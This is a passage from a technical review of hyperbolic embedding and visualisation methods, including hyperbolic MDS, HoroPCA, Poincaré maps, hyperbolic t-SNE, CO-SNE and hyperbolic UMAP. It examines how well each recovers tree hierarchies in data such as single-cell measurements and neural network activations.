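A study of smells shows that hyperbolic MDS can produce a clear pattern that has little to do with a tree. In *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk*, Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues (2026) mapped two datasets at a fixed curvature of −1. One contains 480 sets of ratings, from three people who each scored 160 odorants on 15 qualities such as "fruity" and "burnt". The other lists which of 138 odor labels experts assigned to each of 4,983 molecules. Distances on the map correlated with the original distances at 0.82 for the ratings and 0.69 for the labels.

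In the ratings data, odours with profiles spread over many qualities were near the centre, and those with concentrated profiles were near the rim. The correlation between hyperbolic radius and the profile's entropy, which measures this spread, was −0.77. In the label data, radius increased with the logarithm of the number of labels, with a correlation of 0.87.

The second pattern has a simple explanation that doesn't involve hyperbolic space. If two molecules have K and K′ labels and share m of them, their squared distance is K + K′ − 2m. A three-label molecule is therefore at distance 2 from a one-label molecule and distance 3 from a six-label molecule if it shares no labels with either. Molecules with many labels are far from most others, so any map, flat or curved, that preserves distances reasonably well will tend to place them farther out.

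Medbouhi and colleagues ran permutation tests that kept the map fixed and shuffled the values attached to its points. Such tests can show that radius is related to how diffuse a profile is, but not that the map needed curvature or that the data contain a hierarchy. In the main text, they don't compare the map with a flat fit or a fit to null data. They are careful to describe the map as a descriptive tool rather than as evidence that the brain's representation of smell is hyperbolic. They suggest that odour descriptions organized into an explicit taxonomy with several levels would allow a more direct test.

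### HoroPCA

Hyperbolic embeddings often have ten or more dimensions, so they too need reducing before anyone can plot them. *HoroPCA* (Chami, Gu and colleagues, 2021) adapts PCA to this task. Ordinary PCA gives each point a coordinate along a direction by taking the point's dot product with a unit vector. HoroPCA needs hyperbolic equivalents of the direction and the coordinate.

For directions it uses ideal points, which are the points on the rim of the ball, infinitely far away. To find a point x's coordinate in the direction of an ideal point p, imagine a traveller moving from the centre towards p. Take the traveller's distance from x and subtract the traveller's distance from the centre. As the traveller approaches the rim, the difference settles at

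Bₚ(x) = ln( ‖p − x‖² / (1 − ‖x‖²) ),

which is the Busemann coordinate of x. With p at (1, 0), the centre has coordinate 0, the point (0.5, 0) has −1.10 and the point (−0.5, 0) has 1.10. These are the points' hyperbolic radii with a sign attached. The point (0, 0.5) has coordinate 0.51. In flat space it would be 0, but in hyperbolic space a sideways move also takes a point away from p.

All points with the same Busemann coordinate form a horosphere. In the disk, this is a circle that touches the rim from the inside at p. To project a point onto a line that ends at p, HoroPCA slides the point along its horosphere until it meets the line, so its Busemann coordinate stays the same. If two points are on the same hyperbolic line towards p, the projection also preserves the distance between them.

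Earlier hyperbolic versions of PCA instead moved each point to the nearest point of the target. This is the right choice in flat space, but in hyperbolic space it shrinks the data badly. Chami and colleagues prove that a segment at least r away from the target becomes at least cosh r times shorter, so at a distance of 3 it loses about 90 per cent of its length or more. The projection also depends heavily on where the target is, so these methods need a well-chosen base point for the target to pass through.

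For a two-dimensional map, HoroPCA uses two ideal points and projects each data point to a point in the target plane with the same two Busemann coordinates. There are usually two such points, and HoroPCA chooses the one nearer to a base point. The choice of base point doesn't affect the distances on the finished map. The algorithm picks the first ideal point to maximize the average squared distance between the projected points, then adds the second in the same way.

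Chami and colleagues tested HoroPCA on four graphs that De Sa's group had used: the balanced tree, the moss tree, the diseases and the PhD advisers. They embedded each graph in ten hyperbolic dimensions, then reduced it to two. HoroPCA's average distortion was between 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.18 to 0.37 for the best competing method on each graph and 0.50 to 0.73 for the methods that rely on nearest points. For WordNet's mammals, HoroPCA's distortion was 0.078, compared with 0.534 for principal geodesic analysis, one of the nearest-point methods. On the HoroPCA plot, a reader can follow the path from "feline" to "cat" to "Burmese cat".

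The h-MDS method did well on the balanced tree, at 0.22, but poorly on the moss tree, at 0.74. Its low distortion on the moss tree in the earlier test was the best result from several embedding sizes, up to 200 dimensions. Exact recovery evidently doesn't guarantee a good map after most of the dimensions are removed.

These figures measure how well the two-dimensional map reproduces the ten-dimensional embedding, not how well it reproduces the original tree. If the embedding had put a node on the wrong branch, HoroPCA would score better for keeping it there. Ordinary PCA had a distortion of 0.84 or more, but this isn't a fair test of a flat representation, because the researchers applied PCA to coordinates in the Poincaré ball, where straight-line distances have little meaning near the rim.

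Activations don't come with hyperbolic positions, so a researcher has to map them into the ball before using HoroPCA, typically with the exponential map. If some vectors look deep in the hierarchy only because they have large norms, HoroPCA will preserve that false depth fairly well. Tests on embeddings of known trees can't expose this problem, because those embeddings were computed from the trees themselves.

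### Poincaré maps

The Poincaré maps of Klimovskaia and colleagues are computed from ordinary vectors, without a table of tree distances. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells to learn which cell types develop into which others. Development often branches, so the cells should form something like a tree, with many cells partway along a branch.

The algorithm first builds a graph by linking two cells if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Each link has a weight of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which falls quickly with distance. If the graph is in several pieces, the algorithm repeatedly adds the shortest possible link between any two pieces until everything is connected, because otherwise it could not place the pieces relative to one another. Each added link joins two separate pieces, so the added links never form a loop. Well-separated clusters therefore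 end up connected in a tree, whether or not a hierarchy relates them.

The next step turns the local links into similarities between all pairs of cells. Let A be the matrix of link weights and D the diagonal matrix with each cell's total weight. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and the similarities are the entries of

P = (I + L)⁻¹.

Three cells in a row, a–b–c, with both links of weight 1, give

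| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| b | 2/8 | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| c | 1/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 |

We can also get these numbers by counting. If we keep or delete each link, then choose one root in every connected piece that remains, there are eight possible results. Node c is in a piece with root a in only one of them, where both links remain and a is the root of the whole row, so the entry for a and c is 1/8. Klimovskaia and colleagues prefer this forest accessibility matrix to shortest paths because it gives higher similarity to nodes that lie on many paths, which are often near the root of a hierarchy.

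Each row of P adds up to 1, so it works like a probability distribution. The algorithm gives the points on the disk a matching set of similarities,

qᵢⱼ = exp(−d(yᵢ, yⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp(−d(yᵢ, yₖ)/γ),

where d is hyperbolic distance. It then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, taken in both directions and added up over all rows. For one pair of points, the two directions together contribute (q − p) ln(q/p). In the three-cell example, an exact match to the first row would put b at a distance of 0.92γ from a, and c at 1.61γ. The middle row would put its neighbours at 0.69γ. The map has to compromise, but c ends up roughly twice as far from a as b is, as it should.

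All these distances are proportional to γ, which the user chooses. The disk always has curvature −1, so with a small γ the points of a small graph lie close together near the centre, where the disk is almost flat.

After the user moves a root cell to the centre, each cell's hyperbolic distance from the root serves as "pseudotime", an estimate of how far the cell has developed. The user can also sort cells into lineages by their angle around the root.

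### Tests on developing cells

Klimovskaia and colleagues applied the method to simulated cells, whose branching they knew from the equations that generated them, and to real cells from four sequencing studies. Some of the real cells came from a whole flatworm (a planarian) and from *C. elegans* embryos. They compared the results with those of ten other methods, including PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, diffusion maps, PHATE and ForceAtlas2.

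"Poincaré maps for analyzing complex hierarchies in single-cell data" compares Poincaré maps with other methods on two scores, each running from 0 to 1. Q_local measures how well a map preserves small distances, and Q_global measures how well it preserves large ones. On simulated data with only a few branches, PCA and a neural-network method called SAUCIE also scored well. Poincaré maps were significantly ahead on both scores for the flatworm and *C. elegans* datasets, which have the most branches, and the paper reports that no other method showed the correct branching in every dataset. The published chart shows each method's best result across the settings tried.

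The scores measure how well each map matches shortest-path distances in a graph that links each cell to its 20 nearest neighbours, rather than how well it matches the known tree. Poincaré maps also start from a nearest-neighbour graph, so the reference resembles the method's own input, whereas PCA never uses such a graph. More importantly, one can build this graph for any data. A high score is useful evidence that a map is faithful to the graph, but data without a hierarchy could in principle score well too. The authors chose 20 neighbours because the results looked good and, as they admit, they had no objective way to decide.

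The comparisons with known biology are more direct. In a dataset of blood-cell precursors, only Poincaré maps and t-SNE showed a separate group of lymphoid cells, and t-SNE did not show where the group belonged in the hierarchy. For *C. elegans*, the researchers mapped 40,000 cells and chose a root at random from a group of germline cells that resembled other early cells. Pseudotime then agreed quite well with the age of the embryo, except at the earliest ages. This is probably their strongest result, because the embryo's age does not come from the map.

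In one case, the map contradicted the standard hierarchy of blood cells, which puts neutrophils and monocytes at the same level. The map put the neutrophils further along the monocytes' branch. Klimovskaia and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels in the data, and an earlier analysis with a different method led to the same conclusion. They may well be right, but if researchers count agreement with the known hierarchy as a success and blame disagreement on the labels, the hierarchy is a weak test of the map. Klimovskaia and colleagues say that laboratory work should confirm any hypothesis that comes from a map.

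The user has several decisions to make:

- the number of neighbours k, usually 15 to 30, which has a significant effect on the result
- the width σ and the scale γ, usually 1 or 2, which have smaller effects (the *C. elegans* map used σ = 2 and γ = 3)
- how to prepare the data, typically by reducing them to between 50 and 100 principal components
- the root, if the map is to show depth or time.

The random starting positions made no significant difference in these experiments, so the picture is at least repeatable.

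In *Contrastive Poincaré Maps for Single-Cell Data Analysis*, Bhasker, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue that existing hyperbolic methods are slow and sacrifice global accuracy to preserve local structure. The formula for the divergence makes the complaint about global accuracy plausible, despite the high Q_global scores. If two cells have a similarity of 0.1 in the data and 0.2 on the map, the pair adds about 0.07 to the divergence. If two distant cells have a similarity of 0.000001 in the data and 0.00001 on the map, the pair adds only about 0.00002, although the error in distance is more than three times as large. Correcting any single long distance therefore barely lowers the divergence. MDS has the opposite tendency, since stress counts an error of a given size equally for near and distant pairs. Bhasker and colleagues propose a different training method and report that it represents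 global structure accurately for both simulated and real cells.

### Seven methods on one small tree

In *A Unified Framework of Hyperbolic Graph Representation Learning Methods*, Pérez Casulo, Fiori and colleagues (2026) ran seven hyperbolic methods on the same binary tree, with 31 nodes and a depth of 4. They plotted each node's hyperbolic radius against its angle and judged the results by eye. Most methods put nodes near the root at small radii and leaves at large ones, with the branches at separate angles. Hydra, its refined version hydraPlus, Poincaré maps and a network-modelling method called D-Mercator followed the tree most closely. Hydra was by far the fastest because it needs only one eigendecomposition.

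Another method, HyperMap, separated the levels poorly. It assumes that a network grows over time and that the nodes with the most links are the oldest. In a binary tree, almost all inner nodes have three links, so this rule doesn't distinguish nodes near the root from those just above the leaves. A hyperbolic map can therefore fail even on a perfect tree if its other assumptions are wrong. The test didn't include a flat map, and a tree of 31 nodes is small enough that a good flat layout might also look convincing.

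Pérez Casulo and colleagues did include a flat method in a second test. They took neighbour graphs from three of the cell datasets, hid about a tenth of the links and tried to predict them from the positions of the nodes. The table shows F1 scores as percentages. F1 combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of hidden links that were found.

| Data | Poincaré maps, 2 dimensions | HydraPlus, 2 dimensions | Flat, 2 dimensions | Flat, 8 dimensions | Flat, 16 dimensions |
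|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle switch (simulated) | 57.5 | 51.6 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 74.8 |
| Blood-cell precursors (real) | 29.3 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 30.4 |
| Myeloid progenitors (simulated) | 48.4 | 22.0 | 7.4 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

Poincaré maps with two dimensions did much better than the flat method with two, and on the last dataset they also beat the flat method with 16. That dataset is the most tree-like of the three by the authors' measure, so the result fits the theory. On the other two datasets, the flat method with 16 dimensions matched or beat the hyperbolic maps. However, the flat method predicts links from dot products rather than distances, so it differs from the others in more than curvature. Results also differed greatly between hyperbolic algorithms. On the real cells, hydraPlus did no better than the flat method with two dimensions.

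### From known trees to activations

Nearly all of these tests check whether a method recovers a hierarchy that is present in the data. They are necessary, since a method that scrambles a 31-node tree is unlikely to be useful on a language model. But testing a method on more known trees can't show whether it would also draw a tree from data that has none.

The tests also give the methods easier input than activations would. The graphs used for MDS come with tree distances, or something close to them. If a network stores a tree as perpendicular steps, as in the eight-leaf example, two nodes that are nine edges apart have activations only 3 units apart, because the squared distance equals the number of edges. Hyperbolic MDS on the plain distances would fit the distance of 3, not 9. To recover the tree distances, the researcher would have to square the activation distances first, which assumes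 something about how the network stores the tree.

Poincaré maps partly avoid this problem because they rely on short distances and build up the long ones from links in the graph. If the data include the inner nodes of the tree, and the graph links only points that are one step apart, its paths have exactly the right lengths. But inner nodes in a binary tree have at most three neighbours, so with k set to 15 the graph would also link siblings and cousins, creating shortcuts between branches. The usual value of σ may be unsuitable too. If neighbouring activations are 20 units apart and σ is 1, each link has a weight of e⁻²⁰⁰. L is then almost zero and P is almost the identity matrix, so every point is similar only to itself and the map carries no information about the tree. Researchers who apply the method to activations instead of cells therefore have to choose k and σ again, and without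 a known tree there is no obvious way to tell which choice is right.

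## Hyperbolic t-SNE and CO-SNE

Poincaré maps, like t-SNE, match similarities on the map to similarities in the data. t-SNE is probably the most widely used method for drawing flat maps of high-dimensional data, and several groups have adapted it to the hyperbolic disk.

Ordinary t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. If points i and j are δᵢⱼ apart in the data, the probability that i would choose j as its neighbour is

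p(j|i) = exp(−δᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−δᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all points except i. The average of the two directions, divided by the number of points, gives a single value pᵢⱼ for the pair. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have and is often 30. As *FUnc-SNE* (2025) explains, the algorithm then gives each point its own width σᵢ to match that perplexity, so the widths adapt to dense and sparse regions. On the map, the similarity qᵢⱼ is 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs, where dᵢⱼ is the distance on the page. This is a t-distribution, whose tail is much heavier than a Gaussian's, so moderately dissimilar points can sit far apart instead of crowding together. The algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

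### Forces in the disk

The simplest hyperbolic version leaves the probabilities pᵢⱼ alone and uses hyperbolic distance for dᵢⱼ. The gradient, which tells the algorithm how to move point i, is then

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) · dᵢⱼ/(1 + dᵢⱼ²) · ∂dᵢⱼ/∂yᵢ,

as Xia (2025), in *Revisiting Hyperbolic t-SNE*, a master's thesis at Delft, derives it. Each term acts like a spring between two points. It pulls them together if they are less similar on the map than in the data (p > q) and pushes them apart if they are more similar. The last factor gives the direction of the force, along the hyperbolic line through the two points. Its length is 1 in hyperbolic units, so the middle factor controls how the force depends on distance. That factor peaks at 0.5 when the points are 1 apart, and is only about 0.1 at distances of 0.1 and 10.

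Near the rim of the disk, attraction between different branches pulls points almost straight inwards and repulsion pushes them almost straight outwards, so neither force moves points much around the disk. This is because the geodesic between two such points runs almost directly towards the centre at each end. For two points at the same radius and 90° apart, the angle between the geodesic and the line to the centre is only 6° at a Euclidean radius of 0.9, and 0.6° at 0.99. In flat space, it is 45° at any radius.

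A point that starts on the wrong side of the map may have to travel back through the middle, past other points that repel it. *Hyperbolic network embedding via dimensional annealing and Barnes–Hut approximation* (2026) describes a similar problem in hyperbolic maps of networks, where radial barriers trap gradient descent in poor layouts. Its method gives the points an extra dimension to move through, then gradually shrinks that dimension to zero. Without a similar remedy, the order of branches around a hyperbolic t-SNE map may depend heavily on where the points started.

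As with other maps fitted only to distances, the position of the centre is arbitrary, and nothing in the objective puts a root there.

### A faster algorithm

The exact algorithm has to calculate the repulsion between every pair of points at each step. Attraction takes little computation, because a point has an appreciable pᵢⱼ with only a few neighbours. *Node Embeddings via Neighbor Embeddings* (2025) lists three kinds of shortcut for flat maps: the Barnes–Hut algorithm, interpolation and random sampling. Barnes–Hut divides the map into squares, repeatedly splits each square into four, and treats the points in a distant square as a single point with their combined weight.

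A hyperbolic plane has no such hierarchy of squares, because shrinking a shape changes its angles. Skrodzki, van Geffen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating hyperbolic t-SNE*, use a polar quadtree instead. It starts with a ring that contains all the points, cuts it by angle and by radius into four cells, and keeps cutting until each cell holds one point. Each larger cell stores the number of points inside it and their approximate midpoint. (The exact hyperbolic midpoint would require a separate optimization for every cell.)

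The algorithm computes the repulsion on a point by working down from the largest cells. If a cell's longest internal distance is less than θ times its distance from the point, the algorithm treats all the cell's points as lying at the midpoint. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the smaller cells inside. Setting θ = 0 gives the exact calculation, and most of the experiments use θ = 0.5.

An earlier polar quadtree split each cell into pieces of equal hyperbolic area. It would split a cell reaching from the centre to a hyperbolic radius of 6 at radius 5.3, which leaves long cells in the middle of the disk, where the points start. Skrodzki and colleagues instead split cells halfway between the inner and outer radii, which reduced the time per step by 11 to 64 per cent, depending on the dataset.

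They tested the method on six datasets, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the average time per step and the nearest-neighbour error, which is the percentage of points whose nearest neighbour on the map belongs to a different class.

| Data | Points | Exact, seconds | Quadtree, seconds | Speed-up | Error, exact | Error, quadtree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
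| Human gene samples | 5,372 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 7× | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Myeloid progenitors (simulated) | 8,000 | 2.57 | 0.30 | 9× | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Flatworm cells | 21,612 | 19.3 | 1.62 | 12× | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 191 | 4.57 | 42× | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| WordNet | 82,115 | 273 | 4.84 | 56× | – | – |
| *C. elegans* cells | 89,701 | 316 | 6.31 | 50× | 29.4% | 26.1% |

The speed-up grows with the size of the dataset, as expected, because the computation grows roughly as n log n instead of n². The full *C. elegans* map took 45 minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas Poincaré maps took two to three hours on a graphics card for 40,000 of the cells. The approximation introduced errors of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent on average in the gradients and a few parts in a million in the final value of the divergence, although the maps of the larger datasets preserved neighbourhoods slightly less well.

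Skrodzki and colleagues compare two ways of computing the same hyperbolic map. They show that hyperbolic t-SNE can run much faster, but they don't include flat t-SNE, so they don't show whether hyperbolic maps are better. The nearest-neighbour error measures only whether classes stay together, so a map could score perfectly while arranging the classes in the wrong tree. WordNet is the only dataset of the six with an explicit taxonomy of concepts, and it has no error score because its points don't form clear classes.

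The curvature was −1 throughout. The project's final report, *Hyperbolic Stochastic Neighbor Embeddings*, published by the German Research Foundation (DFG), lists changing the curvature among the plans the researchers left for future work because they ran out of time.

Skrodzki and colleagues also had to keep the points from moving to the rim too quickly. They cut the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each step, by a factor of 1,000. After the first 250 steps, they ended a run as soon as any point came within 0.0001 of the rim. They explain that the disk is small in hyperbolic terms, and estimate that two points this close to the rim on opposite sides are about 80 apart. The distance formula gives 19.8, so there is even less space than they estimated.

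### Two errors in the gradient

Xia found that the gradient published by Skrodzki and colleagues lacks the factor dᵢⱼ. The gradient that Guo, Guo and Yu (2021) give in *CO-SNE* for their own hyperbolic version of t-SNE lacks it too. Xia traces the mistake to the original t-SNE paper of 2008, whose derivation drops a factor of d in one place and a factor of 1/d in another. These omissions cancel in flat space, so the final formula there is correct, but they don't cancel in hyperbolic space.

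Without the factor, the force between two points is ten times too strong at a distance of 0.1 and ten times too weak at a distance of 10. The two formulas generally lead to different layouts, because a two-dimensional map can almost never match every probability exactly. If it could, all the forces would be zero with or without the factor, and the final layout wouldn't be affected.

The program written by Skrodzki and colleagues has a second error, although their paper describes the step correctly. The program omits the factor (1 − ‖y‖²)²/4, which should scale down the Euclidean gradient because it becomes very large near the rim of the disk. As a result, a step at a Euclidean radius of 0.99 is about 10,000 times too long. The program rejects any step that would leave the disk, so the points soon stop moving.

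Xia compared three versions on samples of up to 10,000 points from MNIST, *C. elegans*, the flatworm and WordNet. The version with both errors ended with the highest divergence on every dataset. Correcting the step size lowered it, and also correcting the gradient eventually gave the lowest divergence. The fully corrected version started slowly because the points began within 0.0001 of the centre, where the restored factor makes the forces thousands of times weaker.

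The speed-up holds despite these errors, because the quadtree, which Xia also used, can approximate the repulsion with or without the missing factor. But the errors affect the maps and error rates that Skrodzki and colleagues published, because the optimization that produced them wasn't properly minimizing its stated objective.

### Why points collect at the rim

Correcting the gradient didn't make the maps easier to read. With either gradient, Xia's finished maps had most of their points packed against the rim, although the flatworm map kept some visible structure. The corrected version showed more structure partway through the optimization but then lost it.

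The t-distribution pushes points toward the edge of the disk. It makes similarity proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is hyperbolic distance, so two points must be about 31.6 apart to have a thousandth of the similarity of two points in the same place. The part of the disk within a Euclidean radius of 0.99 is only 10.6 across in the same units. A viewer could zoom out of a flat plot to fit larger distances, but in the disk the points have to move into the thin outer ring, where they are hard to tell apart. Xia gives the example of a point at radius 0.999, which is about 15 from the point directly opposite it and about 16 from a point on its own side that lies a ten-billionth from the rim.

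The MNIST digits also ended up near the rim, although the dataset has no obvious hierarchy. A hyperbolic t-SNE map with most of its points near the rim is therefore poor evidence that the data contain a deep tree.

Xia replaces the t-distribution with a Gaussian, so that similarity on the map is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), with the same σ for all points. At the chosen σ² = 0.2, the two points in the example need to be only 1.7 apart. The resulting maps of all four datasets spread over the visible part of the disk and kept their structure to the end. SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, also used a Gaussian and suffered from crowding in flat space. Crowding should be less of a problem in the hyperbolic plane because it has much more room.

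The choice of σ also affects how hyperbolic the map is. With σ² = 0.01 the MNIST points stayed in a small clump at the centre, and with σ² = 5 they went to the rim again. A small value gives a nearly flat map, as with the scale γ in Poincaré maps. A user who adjusts σ until branches look clear is in effect choosing the curvature by eye.

Xia also measured how many of each point's nearest neighbours on the map were among its 30 nearest neighbours in the data. The corrected t-distribution version did somewhat better than the uncorrected one. The Gaussian version did worst, except on the flatworm data, and fell furthest behind on MNIST. Xia suggests that this measure is too sensitive to small movements in a dense map. This may partly explain the result, but on this evidence the clearer pictures show the data's neighbourhoods less accurately.

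One test in Xia's thesis compares flat t-SNE with both hyperbolic versions on four artificial trees, which have two to four children per node and a depth of 5 or 6. Xia represented each node by a small cluster of points. Flat t-SNE showed the smaller trees fairly well if lines joined parents to children, but the larger ones became cluttered. Both hyperbolic versions generally put deeper nodes nearer the rim, and the Gaussian version used the space better for the larger trees. None of the methods reproduced a tree perfectly.

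This is some evidence that hyperbolic t-SNE helps with trees, but Xia judged the maps by eye, with depth shown in colour. Xia also used a table of distances along the tree as input, which is much cleaner than a set of activations. A numerical score for all three methods, and a run on data without a tree structure, would make the result more convincing.

### CO-SNE

Hyperbolic t-SNE as described so far starts with ordinary vectors. Guo and colleagues designed CO-SNE for points that already lie in a high-dimensional hyperbolic space, such as the features of a hyperbolic neural network. CO-SNE calculates the neighbour probabilities from hyperbolic distances both in the input and on the map.

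Guo and colleagues also object to the t-distribution, but for nearly the opposite reason to Xia's. They argue that it produces too little repulsion in hyperbolic space, so the points stay bunched together. The two accounts may describe different stages of the optimization, since Guo and colleagues analyse the start, when all the points are close together, and Xia examines the finished map.

Their replacement is a hyperbolic Cauchy distribution, in which similarity is proportional to

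γ² / (d² + γ²).

Setting γ = 1 gives the t-distribution. Guo and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which has a sharper peak and so repels dissimilar points more strongly when they are too close. It also reduces the distances needed on the finished map, so two points with a thousandth of the maximum similarity need to be 3.2 apart instead of 31.6. Whatever the original reason, the change deals with the crowded rim in much the same way as Xia's Gaussian does.

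CO-SNE's other addition is a second loss,

H = (1/m) Σ (‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ‖²)²,

where m is the number of points, xᵢ is a point's position in the input and yᵢ its position on the map. This loss is zero if every point has the same radius on the map as in the input. The full objective is λ₁ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus λ₂ times H, usually with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.01. For the first 500 steps the algorithm uses only the divergence, because points are hard to move once they approach the rim.

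H compares Euclidean radii, so it is much less sensitive to depth near the rim. Moving a point from radius 0.5 to 0.1 changes its hyperbolic radius by 0.9 and adds 0.058 to the sum, while moving one from 0.99 to 0.9 changes it by 2.3 but adds only 0.029. H therefore separates the upper levels of a hierarchy from the rest better than it separates the lower levels from one another.

The order of points from centre to rim in a CO-SNE map thus comes from the input. Guo and colleagues show this by turning off each loss in turn, using five clusters in a five-dimensional hyperbolic space, some near the centre and some far out. With only the H loss, the map had the right radii but mixed up the clusters. With only the divergence loss, it kept similar points together but lost the hierarchy, so drawing the map in hyperbolic space wasn't enough to recover the clusters' depths.

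Flat t-SNE and UMAP also did badly in this test, but they received straight-line distances between coordinates in the Poincaré ball, as ordinary PCA did in the HoroPCA comparison. A fairer test would give flat t-SNE the hyperbolic distances, so that only the space in which the map is drawn differs.

### Features of trained networks

Guo and colleagues also applied CO-SNE to a hyperbolic neural network trained to recognise MNIST digits. The network represented each image by 64 features, which they reduced to two dimensions with CO-SNE and with HoroPCA. They used only 100 test images of each digit because HoroPCA ran out of memory on the full test set. A classifier trained on the two-dimensional points reached 61.2 per cent accuracy with CO-SNE and 30.2 per cent with HoroPCA, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

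CO-SNE kept the digits clearly more separate than HoroPCA did, which is not surprising, because CO-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together, while HoroPCA finds directions in which the points are widely spread. The accuracy is little evidence of the value of hyperbolic space, since there is no score for a flat map of the same features. It is even weaker evidence of a hierarchy, because a classifier could separate the digits just as well if they were arranged in a row. Guo and colleagues see a clear hierarchical structure in the picture, but the ten digits have no accepted tree to compare it with.

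The radii in the CO-SNE plot also reflect how the network was built. Guo and colleagues clipped its features at a length of 1, which normally means shortening any longer vector to that length before applying the exponential map. The shortened vectors then all have the same hyperbolic radius, which CO-SNE is meant to reproduce in the plot.

Their other comparisons with HoroPCA are only visual, and both use data that was already hyperbolic. On ten-dimensional embeddings of WordNet's mammals, CO-SNE put "feline" and "canine" near "carnivore", while HoroPCA did not. CO-SNE also showed clearer clusters among 1,000 MNIST images encoded by a Poincaré variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a low-dimensional hyperbolic space and then reconstructs it.

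One of Guo and colleagues' datasets contained gene measurements from 532 mouse blood cells of nine types, which they reduced to 20 principal components and rescaled to fit inside the Poincaré ball. After rescaling, a cell's radius is its distance from the origin. They report that the map captured the known hierarchy, with two types of early cell as its root. They also note that the data weren't centred. Subtracting the average cell from every vector would have changed all the radii, and therefore each cell's apparent depth in the hierarchy.

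Activations from an ordinary network pose the same problem for CO-SNE as for HoroPCA, because their lengths become radii whether or not they reflect depth. CO-SNE is now easy to use on such data. *TSNE vs COSNE*, a documentation page for the current software library TorchDR, runs it alongside flat t-SNE on gene measurements. Before reading radius as depth on a CO-SNE map of activations, a researcher should check whether the lengths of the original vectors track depth.

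### Neighbours, radius and branches

Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence mainly preserves neighbours. It gives little weight to the main branches in a larger version of the eight-leaf tree, with ten levels and 1,024 leaves. If the activations are sums of perpendicular steps, as before, and the perplexity is 30, only 1.4 per cent of each leaf's neighbour probability falls on the 512 leaves on the other side of the top split. In PCA, by contrast, the top split is the largest component, with 11 per cent of the variance.

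Fast versions of t-SNE usually drop even that 1.4 per cent, because they keep only about three times as many neighbours as the perplexity, or 90 here. A leaf's 90 nearest neighbours are all in its own branch of 128 leaves, so the probabilities contain no information about how the eight branches of that size join together. Swapping any two of these branches on the map would leave the divergence unchanged. The map could still show them meeting in pairs near the centre, but the pairing would depend on the starting positions.

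Inner nodes would help, if the data include them, since a chain of close neighbours could then connect the branches.

CO-SNE's radius loss doesn't solve this problem, because it can place a leaf at the right distance from the centre but doesn't constrain the leaf's angle. If all the leaves have the same radius in the input, the loss gives no information about which branches belong together.

To preserve the upper branching, the objective has to give weight to long distances. Skrodzki and colleagues describe h-SNE, which adds a second divergence in which a pair's weight is proportional to 1 + δ² and so increases with distance. In the ten-level tree, a pair of leaves on opposite sides of the top split would have seven times the weight of a pair that shares a parent. Without an acceleration method, h-SNE is slow and works well only up to about 6,000 points.

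## Hyperbolic UMAP and published pictures of trained networks

Like t-SNE, UMAP makes maps that keep near neighbours together, and its standard software can make these maps in hyperbolic space. Several groups have used this option to plot the activations of trained networks on the Poincaré disk.

### From a neighbour graph to the disk

UMAP first links each data point to its nearest neighbours, of which there are 15 by default. If points i and j are δᵢⱼ apart in the data, the link from i to j has a weight of

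exp(−(δᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and σᵢ is a width that UMAP adjusts to the local density. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP then merges the weights in the two directions into a single weight p between 0 and 1.

On the map, two points at distance d have a similarity of q = 1/(1 + a·d^(2b)), where a and b depend on how tightly the user allows points to pack. The algorithm moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy

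Σ [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ].

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, UMAP repels each point from only a few randomly chosen others at each step.

The hyperbolic version changes only the formula for d. UMAP's *Embedding to non-Euclidean spaces* explains that the software uses the Lorentz model rather than the disk because a step past the disk's rim would leave the space. The Lorentz model places the points on a bowl-shaped surface called a hyperboloid and lets their coordinates x and y take any value. Once the layout is finished, the user converts the positions to the Poincaré disk as in h-MDS, dividing x and y by 1 + √(1 + x² + y²). For example, the point (3, 4) maps to a Euclidean radius of 0.82, which is a hyperbolic radius of 2.31.

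UMAP has separate settings for distance in the data and distance on the map, and both are Euclidean by default. Changing only the map setting gives a hyperbolic picture of a neighbour graph built from Euclidean distances. UMAP also moves the points by ordinary steps in x and y. Far from the centre, a given outward step covers less hyperbolic distance, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. The two effects multiply, so at a Euclidean radius of 0.9 in the disk, a force towards or away from the centre moves a point about 90 times less than it would in the middle.

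Hyperbolic UMAP also inherits the weaknesses of UMAP's neighbour graph. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses flat UMAP to study how a language model develops, warns that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure. On the leaves of the ten-level tree, hyperbolic UMAP loses even more of this structure than t-SNE does. With 15 neighbours, each leaf is linked only to the others in its own branch of 16, so the graph splits into 64 separate pieces. The centre of the map is also arbitrary, as it is with hyperbolic t-SNE.

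### A class tree added during training

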